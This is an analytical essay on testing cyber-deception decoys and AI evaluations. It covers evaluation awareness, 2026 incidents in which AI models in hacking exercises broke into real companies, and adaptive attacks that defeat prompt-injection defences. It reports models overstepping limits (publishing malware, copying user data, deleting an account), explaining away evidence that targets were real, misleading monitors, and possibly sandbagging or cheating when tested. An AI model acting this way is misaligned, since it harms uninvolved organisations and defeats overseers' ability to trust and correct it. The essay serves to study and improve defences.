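Developers often test a decoy against a simulated attacker, fix whatever revealed it as a decoy, and then improve the attacker. Each gets better against the other, but these improvements help on a real network only if real attackers behave like the simulated one.

If the simulated attacker examines only greetings, then after many rounds it is an expert on them and the decoy's greetings are flawless. A real attacker who times the replies may still recognise the decoy immediately, even though its test scores kept improving.

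*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations (2023)* provides some evidence that an automated defender's skill depends partly on which attackers it trained against. Its defenders learned to cope with several kinds of simulated attacker, but some attackers were better to train against than others.

Agents can also adapt to quirks of the simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence (2026)* warns that an agent may do very well by exploiting these quirks and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network. It separates the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how well the simulation reproduces the network, its users and its attackers, and how well the designers have modelled the agent's task.

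### Learning in an abstract network

CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, represents a network as a graph of connected machines. Its attackers learn by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and coming to favour those that earn the most points. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* added decoys and honeypots to an example network with nine elements. An attacker gained 1,000 points for taking over a real machine and lost 100 for touching a decoy or honeypot for the first time.

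Each decoy was a copy of an existing machine, so it lacked most of the signs attackers use to recognise decoys, such as suspicious greetings, delays or missing files.

The scoring also gave attackers information they would not normally have. On a real network, an intruder who touches a decoy sets off an alert that only the defender sees. In the simulation, the attacker immediately lost 100 points. Through repeated attempts on the same network, it could therefore learn where the decoys were without learning to recognise decoys on other networks.

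The points largely determine how cautious an attacker should be. If attacking a real machine earns 1,000 points and attacking a decoy loses 100, then attacking a doubtful machine gains points on average whenever it has more than about a 9% chance of being real (ignoring the smaller rewards and penalties). If attacking a decoy lost 5,000 points, perhaps because it ended the whole operation, the chance would have to be more than about 83%. An attacker trained with the first set of points would be reckless where the real consequences resembled the second.

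In this example, learning also made little difference. One of the learning attackers won about 58.6% of the time against decoys and 18.7% against honeypots, while an attacker that chose at random won 59.1% and 18.9%. The researchers explain that random choices worked surprisingly well because only a few actions were possible at any point. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, which is reasonable, but we can learn little from it about how attackers adapt.

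Only the attackers learned in this experiment. If the defender learned too, each side could adapt to the other's habits as well as to the scoring and the network layout. The defender might discover that moving one decoy always confused this attacker, and the attacker might learn where the defender usually moved it. Neither side would learn much from this about people or AI agents who judge a machine by its replies.

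### From simulation to more realistic networks

Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, report that an agent trained in their simulator transferred fully to an emulated network. However, their system had generated the simulator from that same network. The result shows that the simulator was a good copy, but it does not show that the agent could cope with a network it had never seen in any form.

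In a harder test of transfer, Saika and colleagues trained an attacker in one simulator, CyberWheel, and tested it in another, NetSecGame, without further training. The simulators describe machines and actions differently, so the researchers wrote a translation based on the usual stages of an attack, such as discovering machines, breaking in and stealing data. They also tried adding a learned step that makes data from the two simulators look more alike.

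| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Not reported | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and learned step | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An attacker that almost always won in its own simulator won less than half the time in NetSecGame, which was the more similar of the two other simulators the researchers tried.

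Saika and colleagues emphasise that the learned step reduced the gap between the simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But the gap shrank because the attacker got much worse in CyberWheel. It did no better in NetSecGame, so the learned step would not have helped anyone who wanted to use the attacker there.

The learned step appeared much more useful for a transfer to CyberBattleSim, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 100% over 20 attempts. The translation may account for some of this gain, because it makes some choices automatically, such as working through all the known flaws on a machine. The random attacker used for comparison apparently lacked this help. Testing a random attacker with the same translation would have shown how much the training contributed.

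Saika and colleagues also found that the transferred attacker behaved on emulated machines much like an attacker trained there. This does not guarantee that the two are similarly successful, and the researchers leave the full emulation results to future work.

The 37-machine experiment by Nyberg and colleagues is stronger evidence that training in simulation can be useful. They trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's platform for security exercises. The comparable experiments they found had used fewer than ten machines. One of the trained defenders consistently had a lower total cost than the simple rule-following defender, and stopped the automated red team from completing its attack.

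The attacker and the users were still programs, though, and the defenders did not have to deceive anybody. Shutting down a machine has much the same effect whatever the attacker believes, but a decoy works only if the attacker mistakes it for a real system, so training for deception may transfer less well.

### When a crude test is enough

A simulation can help a defender choose where to put a decoy without predicting how many attackers it will catch. Identical decoys have the same telltale signs wherever they are, so leaving those signs out of the simulation may not change which position is best.

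In the CyberBattleSim experiment, decoys near the start of the attacker's path generally held attackers back more than decoys near the end. This makes sense on any network where attackers must pass through certain machines, and the pattern probably doesn't depend on the exact points. The best position for a single decoy is less certain, because it varied with the attacker's learning method and the researchers tested only one small network.

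Comparing different kinds of decoy is riskier. Honeypots reduced attackers' success more than simple decoys did in the simulation, but attackers might recognise one more easily than the other. Suppose honeypots stop 80% of attackers who don't recognise them, and simple decoys stop 40%. If attackers recognise and avoid 70% of the honeypots but only 10% of the simple decoys, the honeypots stop 24% of attackers and the simple decoys stop 36%, which reverses the simulation's ranking.

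Automated tests can also help defenders decide which designs to put through more expensive trials with people. Ayoade, Araujo and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyberdeception Evaluation with Deep Learning*, point out that recordings of old attacks are no use for this because they cannot react to a deception. Their method generates new attacks that change in response to the defence, and they would save human trials for the most promising designs. They expect the method to work best when the defence has only a few possible responses, since an attacker's reactions are then easier to predict. A decoy that fails against these simple simulated attacks probably needs more work, but it may still fail against a person even if it passes.

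## AI models that mistake a test for reality, or reality for a test

When a developer evaluates an AI model, the test environment serves as the decoy. It imitates real conditions, and the developer usually hopes the model will behave as it would in the real world. The model can make the same two mistakes as an attacker looking for honeypots, by taking a test for reality or a real system for part of a test.

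An attacker who mistakes a real server for a honeypot usually leaves, but a model in a hacking exercise has instructions to attack the machines in the exercise. If it mistakes a real server for one of them, it attacks somebody who has no part in the test. Mistaking a test for reality does no harm outside the test and helps the evaluator, because the model shows how it would behave in real use.

A model that correctly recognises a test can also spoil the result by behaving differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. The model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because a simulation has no consequences. It might also deliberately score low, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

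### Asking models to spot a test

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it a transcript and asking whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. A hit is a test that the model correctly identifies, and a false flag is real use that it mistakes for a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well AI models distinguish tests from real use. It tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Results were given as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

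The hit rate and false flag rate depend on how high a score has to be before it counts as "test", so an AUROC alone doesn't determine them. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and the researcher sets the cut-off so that the miss rate equals the false flag rate. An AUROC of 0.83 then means a hit rate of about 75% and a false flag rate of about 25%, while 0.95 means about 88% and 12%.

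Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. However, some of the improvement in Anthropic's family may come from model size, since Haiku is its small model and Opus is a large one.

The mix of transcripts also helped the models a little. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, and the rest were agent sessions. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would have scored about 0.60 from that difference alone.

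In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions and wrongly called them evaluations in about half of their answers. On some of the test collections, three of the leading models correctly gave that answer more than 83% of the time on average. If the two figures were comparable, a "test" verdict would multiply the odds that a transcript was a test by only about 1.7. This is a rough guide, because the figures come from different questions and transcripts.

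The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 almost never chose "evaluation" when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind transcripts from two collections of practical tasks, but it chose "evaluation" about nine times in ten when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers may be reasonable, since a test can consist of useful work. The researchers therefore chose up to five of 20 questions for each model, after finding that one fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

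Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score with each safety test's results, so that readers know how far the model could have adjusted its behaviour. They treat the score as an upper limit because, they argue, a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Saying "this is a test" unprompted

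Developers also count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in its tests for scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the model often worked out exactly what a test was for. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, Anthropic says that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

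*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that such rates are hard to compare because developers measure different things. The rates also leave out any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they are unaware of them. In the same paper, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

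A model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and observe what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments, including one in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In these experiments, strengthening or removing the internal signals associated with test awareness changed how models behaved in situations that matter for safety.

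### Exercises that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges from Irregular, a company that tests models before release. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without Internet access, but the machines were connected to the Internet. Anthropic attributes this error to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

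Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Copied user data and deleted an account |
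| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated Internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | A replica of the Internet, with machines meant for other contestants | Broke into outside systems, but stopped after recognising a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's details |

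Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the case involving Opus 4.7. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the fictional target's internal addresses, and most runs kept to those addresses, but a few models targeted the real domain and "mistook it for part of the challenge".

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The matching name explains only the first of the three. The fault they shared was the open Internet connection.

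OpenAI also reported incidents in Irregular's tests. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, like Anthropic, explained that its models had been told they were in a simulation, while the test systems had live Internet access. These incidents are separate from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape a closed test.

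Less is known about the incidents involving Meta's and Google's models. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 entered and altered an unnamed company's systems after a configuration error by Irregular. Meta didn't say in its statement what the model took those systems to be. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) gives Google's account second-hand. According to that account, which again involves a real company with a matching name, Gemini stopped once it realised that the systems were real.

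Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A model that assumed everything it encountered was simulated would therefore nearly always have been right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of models here because the rare mistakes cause nearly all the harm.

### Whether the models were honestly mistaken

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told there was no Internet access, and such exercises normally include realistic details. Constantin takes a similar view of OpenAI's incidents, arguing that a model that attacks aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what it was assigned to do.

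In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Part of the new case against Mythos 5 comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only 1% during the incident.

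This shows that the model could recognise the evidence when asked about it, but the comparison exaggerates its bias. Nobody asked Mythos 5 the question during the run, and it said nothing either way about 27% of the results. It had also been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without Internet access, and anyone who trusted that would reasonably have discounted some of the evidence. The fresh copies didn't have that prompt. A fairer test would have given them the same prompt, but not the rest of the run.

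The stronger evidence comes from replaying parts of the incidents with something changed. In one set of replays, Anthropic added signs that the Internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the added signs, and in one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

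Replays of the other incidents show that what a model says and what it does can be connected in different ways:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public Internet | It never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It stopped within ten turns in 100% of replays, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
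| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | This fell to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | This fell to 0% |

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, so it had not mistaken reality for a test in the ordinary sense. Instead, it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence about permission did.

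The 5.5% figure also weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in July. It had said that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop when it recognised a real company, and that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better. The replays suggest that the model may have stopped only by chance.

Mythos 5 acknowledged risk less often as the attack went on. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. By the time it published the software, it almost never did.

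A model isn't justified in attacking a target just because the target is probably fake. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked why it was continuing. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if harming a real organisation is less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. Most people would want a model to stop, or at least check, even if the chance were much lower than 5%. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the Internet was real.

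The research model did run such tests. It found evidence on each side, including a genuine security certificate and some replies that seemed impossibly fast, and wrongly concluded that everything was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

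### Realism and labels

A more realistic test is harder to recognise, and its result should better predict how a model behaves in real use. But a model that has been given many realistic tests may then mistake a real system for another test. A developer could avoid this by clearly labelling every test, but the tests would then measure only how the model behaves when told it is being tested.

Realistic tests could plausibly teach models to doubt that real situations are real, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for cases where the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It found them in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution was missing because of a fault. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's behaviour in the incident. A proper test would compare two models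 that differ only in how many realistic simulations they were trained on.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's output described the situation as fake in some way.

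This time the models were right that they were in a simulation. But a test like this one may not distinguish a model that behaves badly only in simulations it correctly recognises, which may be harmless on real systems, from one that assumes everything is a simulation, which is dangerous there. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that its simulation may have been recognisable, for instance because another language model wrote the human messages.

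The exercises in the 2026 incidents had a label, but it was wrong. A false label can be worse than none because the model can use it to explain away real signs of danger.

Telling the model which systems it may attack doesn't reveal whether those systems are real. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the Internet if the prompt had made these limits clear, and the replays with Opus 4.7 support this. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If the limits are stated, the test no longer shows whether a model would respect them unprompted, but this matters little if the aim is to measure hacking skill.

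Giving models a way to quit may also help. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where its target disappeared and gave it the option to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns.

The companies differ, mainly in emphasis, on whether tests should have Internet access. Irregular says controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the Internet and a test without it is less realistic. It plans to check invented names before every run, since new domains appear all the time, and to publish proposed standards. Anthropic wants test environments to meet the same security standards as any other system that runs its models, and has called for a wider discussion of how to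 weigh realism against risk.

Intended Internet access also carries risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the Internet. The model took unauthorised actions there too.

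## How to test against an attacker who adapts

What an attacker knows about a defence can change the result of a test, so testers have to decide how much to tell the attacker. The usual answer in computer security is nearly everything. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from an 1883 work on military ciphers, a defence should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works and lacks only a small secret, such as a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning. It calls success against attackers who are unaware of a defence "an absolute bare-minimum", since such success doesn't show that the defence will withstand attackers who know about it.

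### Lessons from machine learning

Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make a program mislabel them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten ways of detecting such images against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew how it was trained but had no copy of it, and the third knew everything about it. Attackers could evade each of the ten detectors by targeting it specifically.

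One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time with only about 10% more alteration to the images.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and got around every one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

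The same problem returned with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

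Attackers don't always need full knowledge of a defence to adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated attacker that receives no information about the defence except whether each attempt succeeds. PIGuard, a program that detects prompt injection, blocked all of a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with an attacker that also received the detector's confidence scores. The two tests differed in other ways, so the extra feedback may explain only part of the gap.

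Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take, withstood Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of defence still has no standard, independent adaptive test. *MetaPI* (2026) found no existing defence that kept agents both secure and useful under adaptive attack.

### Where decoys are different

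Decoys have the same basic weakness as these defences, because attackers can study a product before they meet it on a network.

But machine-learning tests usually count one successful attack as a failure of the defence, no matter how long the attack took. Nasr and colleagues say they aren't measuring how hard each defence is to break, and that a defence isn't secure just because breaking it takes a cluster of processors a day. By contrast, a decoy that held an intruder for a day would be a success, because the defender could use that time to find and remove them.

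A decoy can still delay an attacker who has learned to recognise it. If checking a machine takes ten minutes, an attacker who checks ten machines loses 100 minutes, even if every verdict is right. A test that records only whether the attacker recognises the decoy would miss this benefit. Bridges and colleagues propose judging honeypots by how believable they are, how faithfully they behave, how much of the attacker's resources they use up, and how much of the defender's.

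Someone attacking a language model can often try thousands of prompts without penalty, but an intruder who experiments on a live decoy may unknowingly set off an alarm. A fair test would therefore let attackers practise freely on their own copy of the product and count every alarm they set off on the target network.

A test should also specify what the defender may keep secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. For decoys, the obvious secret is which machines are fake. Defenders can replace this secret by moving the decoys, and the test measures how much of it attackers can work out. An informed attacker should therefore know the product, its usual settings and the signs that give its decoys away, but should not be given the decoys' addresses.

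A decoy that works against attackers with full knowledge may not work against those who know less, although in machine learning a defence that withstands the first group should also withstand the second. In the Tularosa study, a warning led participants to touch decoys sooner and more often, so an attacker's extra knowledge can help the defender on some measures.

### Six groups

A test needs attackers with three levels of knowledge: no warning, a warning that there may be decoys, and full knowledge of the tells that give decoys away. If nobody warns the attackers, the results cannot show how well the decoys will work once their tells are public. If the test compares only attackers who know the tells with attackers who know nothing, as in Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment, the results cannot separate the effect of knowing the tells from the effect of being told to look.

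At each of the three levels, some attackers should face a network with decoys and others the same network without them, which makes six groups. Tularosa's two-by-two design included four of these groups but not the two with informed attackers.

The networks without decoys show how many real machines people call decoys because they expect to find some. They also show how often the attacker succeeds without decoys, which is essential for interpreting a low number of successes. Singer and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 with them. The decoys may not have caused this difference, because an attacker with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time even if the decoys did nothing.

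The attacker also stole nothing in 10 runs with each of two other decoy arrangements in the same test. Comparing all 30 runs with decoys to the 10 without gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive but rests on two thefts, both in runs without decoys. A task that the attacker usually completes would give much clearer results.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Attackers who practise on the decoys used in the test may remember them. The test should instead use copies with new names, files and addresses. It should also include some decoys from products the attacker has never practised on, because two versions of one honeypot may share a feature that reveals them as decoys.

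Defenders can make the same mistake by designing decoys around the test. Roh and colleagues guarded against this by using 20 new applications, and they fixed each one's difficulty rating before any attack.

The real machines have to vary too. An attacker can easily get a low false flag rate if every real machine is a standard installation. The test should include machines that are old, newly installed, neglected, stripped down or tightly restricted, in roughly the proportions that attackers would meet outside the test. Cordeiro and colleagues' low false flag rate came from repeated judgements of one real SSH service.

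Real and fake machines should follow the same network rules, or attackers may recognise the test's own set-up, as happened when Xie and colleagues blocked outgoing traffic only on honeypots. A defender may still have to restrict decoys more tightly than real machines to contain attackers, even though this makes the decoys less realistic. Attackers could then use that difference to recognise decoys outside the test too. Testers can measure its effect by running the test once with identical rules and once with the defender's intended rules.

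Each group also needs the same budget. Roh and colleagues gave ARTEX 1,200 seconds without decoys and 1,500 seconds with them, although deliberate delays in the decoys' replies used up some of the extra time. The longer limit gave ARTEX more opportunity to break into the real application, so it doesn't weaken the finding that ARTEX never did. But it could have inflated other results, such as the number of fake secrets ARTEX reported.

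The budget also has to be large enough for the attack to be possible. In one exercise by Ghifiardi, six agents shared a computer and averaged only about five turns each before their time ran out. The time limit, rather than the defence, stopped them from stealing anything.

Finally, the attackers shouldn't be able to tell which group they are in. Roh and colleagues kept this information out of folder and task names, but an attacker who ran code on the target could still see revealing project names.

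### Several rounds, with fixed rules

An attacker needs more than one attempt to adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a test of AI agents' security, allows up to 15 rounds and stops at the first successful attack. The attacker remembers earlier attempts and their scores, while the defending agent starts fresh each round.

The number of rounds affects the result, so the two have to be reported together. An attacker with an independent 5% chance of success in each round has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 rounds.

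The rules also have to specify who may change what. If an attacker does better in the fifth round after the defender has moved the decoys, the improvement could come from the attacker's experience or from worse positions for the decoys. A simple schedule avoids this confusion:

| Stage | The attacker may change | The defender may change |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Anything, practising on their own copies | Anything |
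| First rounds | Tactics, after each attempt | Nothing |
| Revision | Nothing | The decoys, recording each change |
| Final rounds | Tactics, knowing what changed | Nothing |

The attacker goes last because any later change to the decoys would be untested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the defence then changes, a new adaptive attack has to account for the new version.

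### Hardening with and without a decoy

Defenders often install decoys while making other improvements, so the decoys may get credit for the effects of those improvements too. In the experiment with real and false keys, Ghifiardi separated the effect of the decoys from that of the other changes by running 60 attacks on a web service with three versions of the page that leaked the key.

The attacker was a small language model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters. Every run limited it to eight requests, eight turns and 90 seconds. Ghifiardi fixed the procedure before the first run and rotated the order of the three versions.

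| Version | What the page returned | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A real key | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a decoy | A false key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough to prevent the thefts. Without that row, the study would have compared 20 thefts with none (p ≈ 0.000002), and a reader could reasonably have concluded that the decoy prevented every theft. Ghifiardi concludes that the hardening prevented the thefts and the decoy served to detect the attacker.

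This is right about the thefts in the experiment, but the hardened version (the middle row) had no thefts for a decoy to prevent. A test of whether decoys add protection needs a second flaw that the hardening missed, so that the attacker still succeeds in, say, half of the hardened runs. The decoy could then stop some of those attacks by identifying the attacker in time.

In a separate check, Ghifiardi gave an attacking program a valid key, so removing the leak could not have kept it out. The program had access until it logged in to a honeypot, and the resulting alert blocked it within about 0.3 seconds. A legitimate program on the same service completed all 100 of its requests. But the attacking program was a fixed script that always logged in to the honeypot, so the check tested the response to an alert, not whether an attacker would trigger one.

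A fourth version, with the real leak still open and decoys elsewhere on the service, would have completed the comparison. The two runs in which an agent ignored the decoys are close to this setup, but they used a different model.

### A small plan with numbers

Suppose a company wants to test a honeypot using AI agents as attackers. It could first measure whether the agents recognise the honeypot as a decoy, then have them run whole attacks. The results below are invented to show how to interpret such tests.

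For the recognition test, the company collects 100 decoys and 300 real hosts. An informed agent judges each one once, in a fresh session, so that one verdict cannot influence the next. It recognises 60 of the decoys and mistakes none of the real hosts for decoys. Its hit rate is therefore 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%.

The false flag rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n independent hosts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

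(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an attacker flags none of 300 independent real hosts as decoys, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below about 1%.

When decoys are rare, a 1% limit can still allow many mistakes. In the earlier network of 10,000 hosts with 100 decoys, this agent could wrongly flag up to 99 real hosts while finding about 60 decoys.

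The same rule gives an upper limit of about 15% for the 0 of 20 thefts in Ghifiardi's experiment, close to the 16.1% Ghifiardi calculates with a slightly stricter method. Roh and colleagues point out that the strength of a "zero of n" result depends on n. ARTEX broke into none of 30 applications when the planned decoys were present, though it had broken into all of them without decoys, and Roh and colleagues put the upper limit on its break-in rate with decoys at 11.6%.

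The 300 hosts have to be independent. Testing one host 300 times mainly shows how the agent treats that host. Suppose 10% of real hosts have a harmless peculiarity that always makes the agent call them decoys, so its false flag rate is 10%. If a company tests one randomly chosen host, there is a 90% chance that the host lacks the peculiarity and the agent gets a perfect score, however many times the company repeats the test.

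| Real hosts | Runs on each | Chance of missing the peculiarity | Upper limit after no false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | Almost 0% | 1% |
| 30 | 10 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 100 | 73% | 63% |
| 1 | 300 | 90% | 95% |

Every row has 300 runs. The last column assumes the agent always gives the same verdict on the same host, which is the worst case. If its verdicts vary, repeated runs add some information, but less than new hosts would. Three hundred copies of one disk image are also little better than a single host.

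For the second part, the company builds 30 different networks and runs each of the six conditions once on each network, making 180 attacks. In each attack, the agent tries to steal a particular file. The company has chosen tasks that the agent completes about 80% of the time without decoys. With 30 runs per condition, it would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 40%.

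| Attacker's knowledge | Thefts without decoys | Thefts with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Warning only | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Full knowledge of the tells | 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

If the company had tested only unwarned attackers, it could have announced that its decoys reduced thefts by more than 60%. The warning makes little difference, but against informed attackers the decoys reduce thefts by only 17%. Even that reduction could be due to chance, because a simple comparison of 24 thefts with 20 gives a p-value of about 0.38. Confirming a difference of this size would take roughly 170 runs per group.

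The company should also compare how long the thefts took and when the first alarm went off. If informed attackers needed an extra hour to steal the file, the decoys might be worth having even with 20 thefts out of 30, provided the defender can respond within that hour.

### Pessimism, cost and secrecy

Some defenders may object that assuming a fully informed attacker is too pessimistic, since most visitors to a honeypot are simple scripts that don't check whether it is a decoy. This objection is stronger for decoys than for defences against prompt injection. In one case, Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, so secrecy helped the defender fairly little. But in Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment, knowing the signs of a decoy raised the recognition rate from 19% to 97%.

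That gap is a good reason to report results for all three levels of attacker knowledge. A company that mostly faces scripts can rely mainly on the result for unwarned attackers, while one that expects a determined group should look at the result for informed attackers. Either company should still know both results, in case its attackers become informed later.

Repeated rounds are expensive, especially with human attackers, who cannot forget an earlier round. Each group therefore needs different participants, and the Tularosa study needed more than 120 for four groups. Rounds with AI agents are much easier to repeat, and Ma and colleagues found that an automated attacker could adapt with only a few attempts. A developer can therefore start with informed agents and stop early if they recognise nearly every decoy.

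If the agents fail to break the defence, the developer still needs people to try. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks always need careful adjustment to the particular defence and cannot be automated. On a selection of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Participants in a competition, which had more than 500 overall, together beat every case in that selection. The comparison favours the people because there were so many of them, but it shows that an automated attack can miss weaknesses. Expert time is best spent on designs that have already survived the cheaper tests.

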